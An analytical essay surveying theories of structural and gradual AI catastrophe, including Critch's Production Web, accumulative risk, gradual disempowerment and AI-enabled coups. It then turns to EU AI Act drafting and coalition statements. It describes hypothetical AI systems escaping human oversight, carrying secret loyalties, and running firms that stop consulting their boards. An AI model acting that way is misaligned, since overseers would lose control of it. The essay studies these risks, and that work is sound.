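His main story, the "Production Web", begins with software that helps managers run companies, and they find that it can do almost all of their work. Companies that use it make decisions faster, so the others have to adopt it or fall behind. Automated companies in construction, utilities and other industries start trading mostly with one another, until they can operate without anyone else. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and they struggle to show any harm because goods are very cheap and competition law is based on consumer welfare.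 By the time people realise that the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then retold the story with the steps rearranged. Engineers automate their jobs before managers do, or banks automate themselves instead of losing their customers to digital currencies, but the ending stays the same. He called this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue whoever carries out each step. His example was a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one person to stay away.

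This is close to the one-agent test of 2019, and Critch cited Zwetsloot and Dafoe, but he thought they had paid little attention to the control loops that keep such a process going. In his story the loop is competition, which eliminates any company that slows down. He had also recently learned that sociologists use "field" to mean a social space in which surrounding processes explain what people do. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who had helped him with the concept, explained it under the name tkgilbert in terms that would be familiar at FAccT. Gilbert wrote that understanding such a failure requires asking whether the market has monopolies, whether companies have captured their regulators and whether unions exist.

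Some readers objected that the story still depends on a rogue system, because an AI that faithfully served its company's shareholders would not let the oxygen they breathe run out. Critch replied that a board might tell its automated chief executive to stop checking in, because the meetings slow the company down and its rivals have stopped holding them. Every board would prefer that all the companies slow down together, but they fail to reach an agreement.

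Whether this reply works depends on how much a company loses by continuing to listen to people. Suppose a company that listens grows by 9% a year and its rival by 10%. After a century the rival is about 2.5 times as large, a big lead but one the other company can survive. If listening cuts growth to 5%, the rival ends up about 105 times as large and can probably outbid the other company for anything. Critch's critics expected companies to lose very little in the long run by keeping human values. He agreed about the long run, but feared that ruthless companies would gain a decisive lead early on.

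### From everyday harms to collapse

Critch started from markets. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh instead asked whether the harms that AI ethics researchers study could add up to an existential catastrophe.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes between decisive and accumulative existential risk from AI. Most writers on existential risk describe the decisive kind, in which an abrupt event, such as a superintelligence seizing the world's resources, causes the catastrophe. In the accumulative kind, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a further event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this with climate change, where each emission seems minor.

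Her example is the "perfect storm MISTER", named for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Both democracies and dictatorships watch their citizens closely. People can no longer tell real recordings from fakes, and criminals can take over insecure household devices and use them in attacks.

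In this scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents, and already unstable financial markets crash. People riot, and years of disinformation have left them too divided to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to respond together. Regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may never recover.

Kasirzadeh's central claim is that the harms make one another worse. Suppose, as an invented example, that a huge blackout has a 1% chance of destroying a healthy society, and that the society then develops five weaknesses. The chance rises to 6% if each weakness adds one percentage point, but to 32% if each doubles it. The argument therefore depends on how strongly the harms interact, and Kasirzadeh called for computer simulations to study this.

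She also considered the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replied that modern societies are far more connected, and pointed to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That explains how a crisis could spread, but not why nobody could recover from it. Most economies did recover from the pandemic. Connections also let one region help another, so permanent collapse requires a great many places to fail together and not recover.

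Her scenario also involves a malicious actor, since somebody launches the cyberattack. Like the slope in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's avalanche analogy, the accumulated harms explain why the attack is so destructive, but not why it happens.

Kasirzadeh concluded that the two kinds of risk need different oversight. Decisive risk calls for central control of the most advanced AI, somewhat like nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risk, she proposed a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do. In such a network, an agency that investigates spyware or fraud would also help prevent a catastrophe, so AI ethics researchers and safety researchers would both have reason to want it properly funded.

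### A state that lives on AI income

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues, including David Krueger, describe a catastrophe that requires no single decisive event. They argue that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. They consider the second reason more important and easier to overlook. If AI does the work, institutions lose much of their incentive to look after people, and any that keep people in charge may lose out to those that don't.

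Taxes show how this could happen. Suppose a country has a national income of 100, of which 60 is wages and 40 is profit. (In the United States, the labour share has been around 60% for over a century.) The state taxes both at 30%, so it collects 30, including 18 from wages. The state has a financial reason to fund schools and hospitals, because educated and healthy workers earn more. It also has a reason not to provoke workers. If strikes cut wages by a sixth, the state loses a tenth of its revenue, and more if profits fall too.

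Now suppose AI raises national income to 200 while wages fall to 20. The state collects 60, twice as much as before, but only 6 comes from wages. If every worker stopped working for a year, the state would lose only a tenth of its revenue, and the AI systems would keep running. A finance minister might raise more money by approving a data centre than by improving a school. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", whose governments live on income such as oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens.

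The state could respond by sharing the money. If it pays workers 40 of its 60, their income after tax rises from 42 to 54, but 40 of that 54 now comes from the government, which could threaten to stop paying. Kulveit and colleagues say that people who have lost their economic power must rely on the state to treat them well, just when it has less reason to. They still propose progressive taxes on AI revenue to pay for redistribution, but they don't think it would be enough.

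The state's reliance on soldiers and police also limits its power, because they can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats the people they come from risks a revolt. If AI systems do most of the surveillance and fighting, the government needs fewer people to obey it and can break up protests earlier. Elections might continue, but the government would risk less by ignoring what voters want.

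Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well while losing their influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction.

### Where the chain could break

The weakest part of the argument is the link between work and political influence. The economy of the American South depended on the work of enslaved people, but that work gave them almost no say in government. Most pensioners have stopped working, yet politicians in democracies are careful not to upset them. A state's need for labour seems to help people mainly when they are free to refuse to work, and voting can protect people whose labour nobody needs.

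Oil states also differ. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and has remained one. Perhaps income that doesn't depend on citizens is dangerous mainly where democratic institutions are weak. A defender of the theory could answer that Norway still needs its teachers, soldiers and tax officials, and that pensioners live among workers who will defend their pensions. Kulveit and colleagues stress that nobody has seen a society that could do without human labour, so examples from the past can't settle the question.

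Owning shares in AI companies might also protect citizens, who would then depend less on each year's budget. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership would protect them, citing the English landowners who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution even though they started out rich. But those landowners lost power to other rich people, a much milder outcome than everyone losing power to machines. The example suggests that wealth alone doesn't preserve influence, though it may still offer some protection.

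Finally, wages might not fall at first. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow for a while and then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, rising wages would not be reassuring, and early wage figures would do little to test the theory.

### Seizing power with fewer accomplices

In the tax example, citizens gradually lose power without anyone planning it. In 2025 Tom Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, considered how a small group might seize power on purpose. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a country needed many soldiers and officials, who could refuse to help, but AI systems could do those people's jobs.

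Davidson and his colleagues worried about systems loyal to a particular leader instead of the law, secret loyalties built into a system during development, and a small group having exclusive access to the most powerful AI. They recommended rules against using AI for coups, audits to find hidden loyalties, and wider access to powerful systems.

A coup of this kind is both misuse and structural risk. The plotters are to blame, and arresting them would stop that plot. But as long as one person can command an army of AI systems, someone else may try. This theory also comes closest to the critics' worry about concentrated power, because it allows for human winners. Kulveit and colleagues thought earlier debate had often focused on small groups gaining power, and asked people to also consider that humans in general might lose power to AI.

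### Who "humanity" is

Like Young's structural injustice, gradual disempowerment can result from ordinary people following accepted rules. But most of these theories include much less than Young's about who loses and gains.

In Critch's story, almost no one suffers before the catastrophe, which harms nearly everyone. Workers replaced by machines get "very generous retirement packages", and everyone enjoys cheap goods. The story isolates the effect of competition, since the outcome doesn't depend on greedy employers, but it also leaves out most of what a fairness scholar would want to study. In practice, some workers would lose their jobs without a generous package and would probably lose their influence years before shareholders did.

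Kulveit and colleagues define alignment as how far a system satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively, and say they don't intend to argue whether today's institutions are just. They acknowledge that states and markets have done terrible things to people. But an economy that satisfies most of its members can still fail someone like Kasirzadeh's borrower, Mandy, who can't afford to live in a thriving city.

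One of their own examples makes the omission clearer. They write that Indigenous cultures in North America are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence within modern states, and suggest that the same may happen to human culture as a whole. This treats Indigenous people as a comparison for everyone's future, although they have already lost much of their power. If influence depends on being needed, governments should also be less responsive to others who are shut out of paid work, such as refugees without permission to work. Researchers could look for that effect now, and the results would be useful whether or not AI ever replaces most workers.

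Kasirzadeh pays the most attention to unequal harm, and her scenario includes discriminatory profiling and widening inequality. But she selected harms that could have large effects on the whole system, and wrote that not all social risks have existential implications. A regulator who cared only about existential risk could accept her argument and still ignore Mandy's debt, unless enough borrowers were in the same position to threaten the economy. Dafoe's treatment of inequality as an existential risk factor has the same limitation. Kasirzadeh gives catastrophic-risk researchers another reason to take present harms seriously, but AI ethics researchers already took them seriously without it.

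### Slow adoption

Much of this assumes that organisations will hand over work to AI as soon as it is good enough. Arvind Narayanan, who had earlier co-written a textbook on fairness in machine learning, and Sayash Kapoor questioned that assumption in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They say that calling AI normal is "not to understate its impact" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025), and they also count electricity as a normal technology.

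The essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes the invention of new methods, the development of products, and diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt the products and adapt to them. These happen at different speeds. In his slides, Narayanan classes a language model as an invention and a code editor that uses it as a product, and adds that testing a model doesn't show whether products based on it are useful. Aalborg University, which assigns the essay to its students, summarises it as concluding that change will be gradual, over decades, and that existing institutions can keep humans in control.

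Slow diffusion is a better objection to a sudden takeover than to gradual disempowerment, which might take decades anyway. But slower change would still give voters more time to respond. If wages in the tax example fell from 60 to 20 over five years, voters might have only one or two elections. Over fifty years they would have ten or more and could try several remedies, though they would first need to notice the change, and a slow decline is easier to ignore.

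The essay also bears on Critch's argument that companies slow to automate would lose out to competitors. If habits, laws and the difficulty of reorganising work slow every company down, a cautious one loses less by waiting. Evidence on whether early adopters drive their rivals out of business would help decide between the two views.

Narayanan and Kapoor examined accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, and recommended "resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks". Kasirzadeh fears that society will lose its resilience, so she and they could support many of the same measures, such as backup power supplies and well-staffed regulators, even though they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument isn't a case against regulating today's AI because, as a review in Jotwell points out, it does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes,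 lost jobs and environmental damage.

*AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply from 2026, argues that the essay is still popular mainly because people, including the reply's author, would like it to be true. That may explain the essay's popularity, but it doesn't show where the argument goes wrong.

Later in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint text with the team that wrote "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development and may soon escape human control. Both groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until much more capable systems arrived, and that such systems would not be normal if they arrived and spread soon. They still disagreed about how likely that was, but they agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments need more transparency from companies and more expertise of their own. Stix and Maas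 had hoped for this kind of agreement.

### Would people just let it happen?

An objection from sociology and STS is that these theories leave out people's ability to fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticised both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He complained that in their accounts, feedback loops only make matters worse and the public mostly looks on.

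Jedlička's examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. He also expects AI to spread differently under different governments. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers and may cushion job losses better, while the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies use AI. That makes the "global and permanent" loss of power that Kulveit and colleagues describe harder to imagine.

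This correction is useful but goes a little too far. People do protest in Kasirzadeh's scenario, and her diagram of accumulating harm allows for temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss protest, but expect automated surveillance to make it less effective. They also argue that countries that restrict AI may fall behind those that don't. Neither theory gives a good explanation of when protest movements succeed.

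The writers' strike supports both sides. It shows that people can resist, but strikes pressure studios because studios need writers. If AI could write the scripts, the next strike would be weaker. People who want lasting protection therefore have a reason to bargain for it while employers and governments still depend on their work.

The alternative Jedlička imagines is a conflict between people whose living depends on the AI industry and people who have lost work or independence because of it. He thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives, and calls this a social singularity. Resistance might prevent a gradual loss of control, but it could also lead to violence.

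### From stories to measurements

These theories are still mostly scenarios, which researchers have only begun to make more precise. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents gradual disempowerment as a flowchart in which capable AI comes into wide use, people lose their jobs to it, and they can no longer afford to survive. It concludes that much of the work of managing this risk would come late in the chain, in how society integrates AI and makes sure people's needs are met. A flowchart makes it easier to see where to intervene, but it can't show how likely each step is or how long it would take.

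Kulveit and colleagues proposed tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major company decisions made mostly by AI systems, and the complexity of new laws, which would indicate whether people can still understand them. If these figures rose steadily while governments remained just as responsive to voters, the theory would look weaker.

Most of the proposed figures compare people as a whole with AI, which could hide the inequality that Young wanted to explain, just as Kilian's index did. If all workers earn the same, total wages fall by a tenth whether everyone takes a 10% pay cut or one worker in ten loses all their pay. Researchers would therefore also need to record whose wages fell.

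## Shared words in European law and political coalitions, 2024–2026

Researchers can use a word like "systemic" loosely, but a company needs to know which risks the law requires it to test for. European lawmakers faced this problem when they regulated the most capable AI models. People who write joint statements about AI face a similar one, because they have to turn a general worry into demands that every signatory will accept. What the lawmakers and statement writers left out helps show how far AI ethics and catastrophic-risk researchers agreed.

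### The legal definition

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models carry "systemic risk". A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, can perform many different tasks. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it.

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act, quoted in *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread widely as other companies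 build on the models.

Both communities could find their concerns in this definition. Fundamental rights in EU law include privacy and freedom from discrimination, while safety and public security cover weapons and loss of control. But the words "specific to" could exclude any risk that weaker models also pose, and much of the later argument about discrimination concerned how to read those two words.

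The Act left the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply. Independent experts published drafts from November 2024 and a final version in July 2025, with comments from hundreds of companies, academics and civil society groups. Matthias Samwald chaired the working group on risk assessment, and Yoshua Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report, chaired the one on technical safeguards. The definition of systemic risk mattered a lot because most of the commitments applied only to providers of models with that risk. According to the European Commission, the March 2025 draft had 16 such commitments, and 2 on transparency and copyright for all providers.

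| Version | Risks every signatory had to assess | Other harms to fundamental rights |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Companies could add others, such as large-scale surveillance |
| December 2024 | Cyberattacks; the same weapons; large-scale manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Companies had to consider privacy, surveillance and sexual abuse imagery when looking for further risks |
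| March 2025 | Cyberattacks; the same weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Optional, and now including discrimination |
| July 2025 | The same four as in March | Companies have to consider fundamental rights when looking for further risks |

### How discrimination left the list

In November the drafters listed large-scale illegal discrimination alongside nuclear weapons. In December they kept discrimination on the list but excluded intentional misuse. They also attributed the discrimination to a model's "propensities", meaning what the model tends to do, as distinct from what it is capable of doing.

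The March draft made discrimination an optional risk to assess. METR, which tests advanced AI models, drew on that draft for a sample safety policy that lists cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and manipulation. The difference between propensities and capabilities can't fully explain the change. The December draft also classed a tendency to deceive as a propensity and used it as an example of how people might lose oversight of a model, yet loss of control stayed on the list. A better explanation is that deception becomes more dangerous as a model becomes more capable, whereas a weak model can discriminate as readily as a strong one.

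The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, attributed the change to this narrow reading in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (CDT, 2025). In an invented example, an old and a new model for screening tenants each wrongly reject 2% of applicants from one ethnic group. Letting agents used the old model on 10,000 of these applicants, and it wrongly rejected 200. The new model is cheaper, so agents use it on 10 million, and it wrongly rejects 200,000. The harm is a thousand times larger, but the narrow reading doesn't count it as a systemic risk because the fault isn't specific to the new model's capabilities. CDT wanted the scale of the harm to count, and pointed out that under the Act systemic risks grow with a model's reach as well as its capabilities.

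The drafters' reading fits the definition better, because a risk's reach matters only if the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. CDT's reading fits the rest of the Act better, since a recital (an introductory passage explaining a law's purpose) lists harmful bias, discrimination and threats to privacy among the risks of these models.

CDT also answered the drafters by their own standard, citing research which found that larger models could be more prejudiced against speakers of African American English, even though they understood the dialect better. If so, some discrimination does come with greater capability. One finding about one dialect can't show how common the pattern is, but it is a good reason to make companies look for it.

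### Would other laws do the job?

The drafters took these harms seriously but thought them "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as those on data protection and online platforms. This division is reasonable if the other laws do cover these harms.

CDT argued that they leave large gaps. Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply only to finished products in certain categories, not to the underlying models. The EU's law on online platforms requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In the example, software for screening private tenants may fall outside the Act's high-risk categories. Even if it doesn't, the small firm that sells the software can't retrain the model it runs on. Ordinary discrimination law would still apply, but a rejected tenant would first have to find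 out that software had influenced the decision.

Because some risks were optional, a company's first decision about what to examine could also keep a harm hidden at every later stage. A company had to decide in advance what level of each required risk would be unacceptable, but it had no such duty for an optional risk it left out. Outside assessors had to check only the risks that the company had identified. *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (5Rights Foundation, 2025) adds that companies could refuse to tell developers who build on their models about optional risks they had not selected.

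WITNESS's *EU AI Act* (2025) and the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which had taken part in the drafting, also objected that the March draft weakened fundamental rights. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson instead criticised the draft for asking people to take a provider's size into account. She replied in *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that "what matters is the scale of the harms".

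Companies were also pressing the drafters. The law firm Slaughter and May noted that several large providers had said they would not sign the previous version. Because the code was voluntary, the drafters had a practical reason to shorten the list. That doesn't show that they moved discrimination for this reason, and the reasons they gave were legal.

### The final Code

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gave the objectors part of what they wanted. It did not return discrimination to the list of required risks, but it restored some importance to fundamental rights. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that analysed the Code, signatories have to list possible systemic risks by considering harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. So a company can't simply ignore discrimination, but it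 decides for itself whether the discrimination it finds is systemic. If in doubt, it has to consult the Act's definition of systemic risk, which contains the words "specific to".

The chairs and vice-chairs held to the narrow reading. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they called the link to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the definition and urged the Commission to say that the duties applied only to risks specific to the frontier. They had written the chapter assuming it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the Act's threshold. They also wanted the EU's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

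A small regulator overseeing hundreds of models may check none of them properly. That is a good reason to limit how many companies the rules cover, but a weaker one for limiting the kinds of harm they cover. The most advanced models are likely to be among the most widely used, so their makers are well placed to find discrimination that could affect millions of people.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. No published decision appears to have settled whether a company may leave large-scale discrimination out of its assessment.

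### Systemic but not structural

The drafting shows how different the legal term is from the structural perspective. In November the drafters allowed for systemic risks that developed gradually, through feedback loops, or with no clear actor behind them. Gradual disempowerment, in Kulveit and colleagues' sense, would have fitted that description.

In December they proposed new considerations for choosing risks, giving weight to harm that could happen quickly or that a small group could cause, and to whether a model's provider could assess the risk. These considerations suit a code that companies sign one at a time, but they are a poor fit for risks that meet Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, meaning that a change by one company would barely reduce them. A company can test whether its model would help someone make a weapon, but it can't test in a laboratory whether its rivals will rush if it delays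 a release.

Fairness scholars' structural concerns fit the Code no better. A provider can compare how its model answers people who write in different dialects, but it can't see the rents and wages that left Kasirzadeh's borrower, Mandy, unable to live in her city. In December the drafters did also give weight to harms that build up across society, and they listed dependence on a small number of models as an additional risk. But the Code favoured dangers that a company can look for in its own model, and catastrophic-risk researchers had proposed more of those than fairness scholars had.

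### A declaration with many reasons and few demands

Bengio and the sociologist Alondra Nelson co-sponsored *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* at the United Nations in September 2024, and 21 people signed it. Mila, Bengio's institute, dates it to 22 September, while GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a "global public good"* gives 26 September.

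The signatories from AI ethics included Nelson, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, and Francesca Rossi, IBM's global leader for AI ethics. Other signatories included Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety published the 2023 extinction statement, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. All of them promised to work on "both ongoing harms and anticipated risks", and to consider future generations without discounting present harms.

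The signatories included both communities' reasons but committed themselves to very little. They supported the UN's efforts and wanted safety to come before "rapid advancement at any cost", but did not propose a law or a limit on any company. This is almost the reverse of an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do but not on why.

That made the text easy to sign, including for executives from Google and Alibaba, but it meant leaving out profit and corporate power. The text also refers to "potential major global risks" instead of extinction. Still, the declaration is evidence that some prominent people from the two communities were willing to endorse each other's concerns a year after the quarrels of 2023.

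### One demand with many reasons

The superintelligence statement of October 2025, which the Future of Life Institute published, comes much closer to what Stix and Maas had in mind. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. According to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*, more than 1,500 people signed, and the dangers they named included loss of freedom and dignity as well as possible extinction.

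A computer scientist might support the ban because nobody knows how to control such a machine, and a religious conservative because machines shouldn't take humanity's place. Neither has to accept the other's reason. According to the Future of Life Institute, early signatories included Bengio, the nationalist broadcaster Steve Bannon, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice and the former Irish president Mary Robinson.

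Even a single demand can be unclear about what it would ban. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) describes the statement as being about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would only have to match people at a wide range of tasks. A ban on AGI would take effect much earlier than a ban on superintelligence.

No well-known fairness or STS scholar appears among the early signatories that the institute highlighted. None seems to have published a reason for refusing, so their absence could mean opposition, lack of interest or that nobody asked them. The "Stochastic Parrots" statement of 2023 suggests one possible reason. It described powerful digital minds as imaginary, and a person who signs a call to ban something may appear to accept that companies can build it. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible would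 lose nothing from a ban but would gain nothing either, since the company behind Mandy's loan could obey it and carry on as before.

### The Pro-Human declaration

In January 2026 a coalition of campaigners, unions and faith groups met in New Orleans to ratify a longer text, which the Future of Life Institute helped to coordinate. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), published on 4 March, has 33 principles under five themes, including avoiding concentration of power, though Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported 34 principles. The declaration's website lists 908 people and 313 organisations as signatories.

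In *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, Hardin (2026) names the technology critic Meredith Whittaker, the person of most interest here, among the supporters, along with Bengio, Stuart Russell, Bannon and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. The announcement mentions none of the "Stochastic Parrots" authors, but it names only some of the supporters.

Of the four coalition texts, this declaration has the most about structure. The coalition opposed AI monopolies and undue corporate influence over regulation, which are concerns like Whittaker's. It also opposed "societal lock-in" and AI that leaves its users less capable, concerns that could come from the literature on gradual disempowerment. It combined these ideas with blame, calling for criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm and a rule to stop companies from using AI as a "liability shield". Elish's moral crumple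 zones are one reason to want such a rule.

But the signatories agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, so their agreement is looser than the number of principles suggests. Bannon and Nader can both say that AI monopolies "must be avoided" without agreeing whether to break up large companies or regulate them more closely. Some principles may also conflict in practice. The coalition wanted independent reviews before anyone develops a highly autonomous system, but these reviews could concentrate power just as an expensive licence would.

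The most popular principle in the institute's polling, with 83% support, was that humanity must remain in control of AI. A fairness scholar would ask which people would have that control.

None of the 33 principles mentions discrimination, racial bias or damage to the environment. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main American union federation, supported the spirit of the principles but published its own supplement. It warned of "discriminatory and anti-worker outcomes" and called for collective bargaining and protection of workers' civil rights. It also rejected the idea that AI adoption is inevitable.

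The coalition may have left discrimination out to keep its conservative members, since racial bias divides American politics far more than child safety does. The published record doesn't confirm this inference. The criticism that Dawn reported came instead from people in Silicon Valley and the White House who called the institute's work "doomerism" that would help China.

### A different text with different names

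A statement from later that month suggests what would persuade more AI ethics scholars to sign. The Elders, a group of former political leaders, published *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (The Elders, 2026) on 27 March. Its 16 signatories included Kate Crawford, whose warnings about distraction Baum had tried to answer in 2018; Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of science and technology; Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist known for early work on algorithmic fairness; and Nelson, Bengio and Russell.

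The signatories named discrimination, mass surveillance and the electricity and water that data centres consume. They also warned that biological, chemical and nuclear risks "could be catastrophic", and wanted AI safety to cover the technology's social, political and economic impact. They did not mention superintelligence or extinction.

Bengio and Russell supported both this text and the Pro-Human declaration within a month, so some safety researchers were willing to accept either set of omissions. Prominent STS and fairness scholars, including Crawford and Suchman, joined a statement that treated present harms as central. Their signatures don't establish that they would have refused if the statement had included superintelligence, because the group was small and The Elders may have seemed a more acceptable host than the institute behind the pause letter.

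### Pacing the Frontier

The open letter of July 2026 was for employees of leading AI companies, so it had a different group of signatories. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the public list made on the day it appeared, contains 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google.

Most fairness and STS scholars work elsewhere, so they could not sign. One signatory, Laura Weidinger of Google, had worked on their subjects and was first author of the paper on sociotechnical evaluation. Rohin Shah and Victoria Krakovna also signed, as did Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September.

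The signatories asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They feared that capabilities would grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them, according to 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they also acknowledged that no laboratory could realistically slow down alone, which is nearly the same as the 2019 version of the structural argument.

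The signatories therefore agreed on fairly specific reasons but put off the main disagreement about action. The letter asked for the means to slow development if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026), so people who wanted an immediate pause could sign it alongside people who hoped never to need one. OpenAI endorsed the letter by saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

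Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. Axios noted that sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres had once led the campaign for a slowdown, but that founders and chief scientists were increasingly taking it up. To a critic of corporate power, this could look like companies helping to write the rules for their own restraint, which the Pro-Human coalition had warned against. The companies' help may still be necessary, because checking whether they have slowed down requires access to their computers and records. The individual signatures are harder to dismiss as public relations. Of the 1,134 signatories, 267 stayed anonymous, perhaps because they thought signing could harm them even though some of their bosses had signed.

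The request itself offers AI ethics scholars little. A tool that measures how fast a company is developing AI would not show how its software treats tenants or borrowers. Inspectors with access to the company could examine both, but governments would have to assign them to check the treatment of tenants and borrowers too, and signatories did not have to agree to that.
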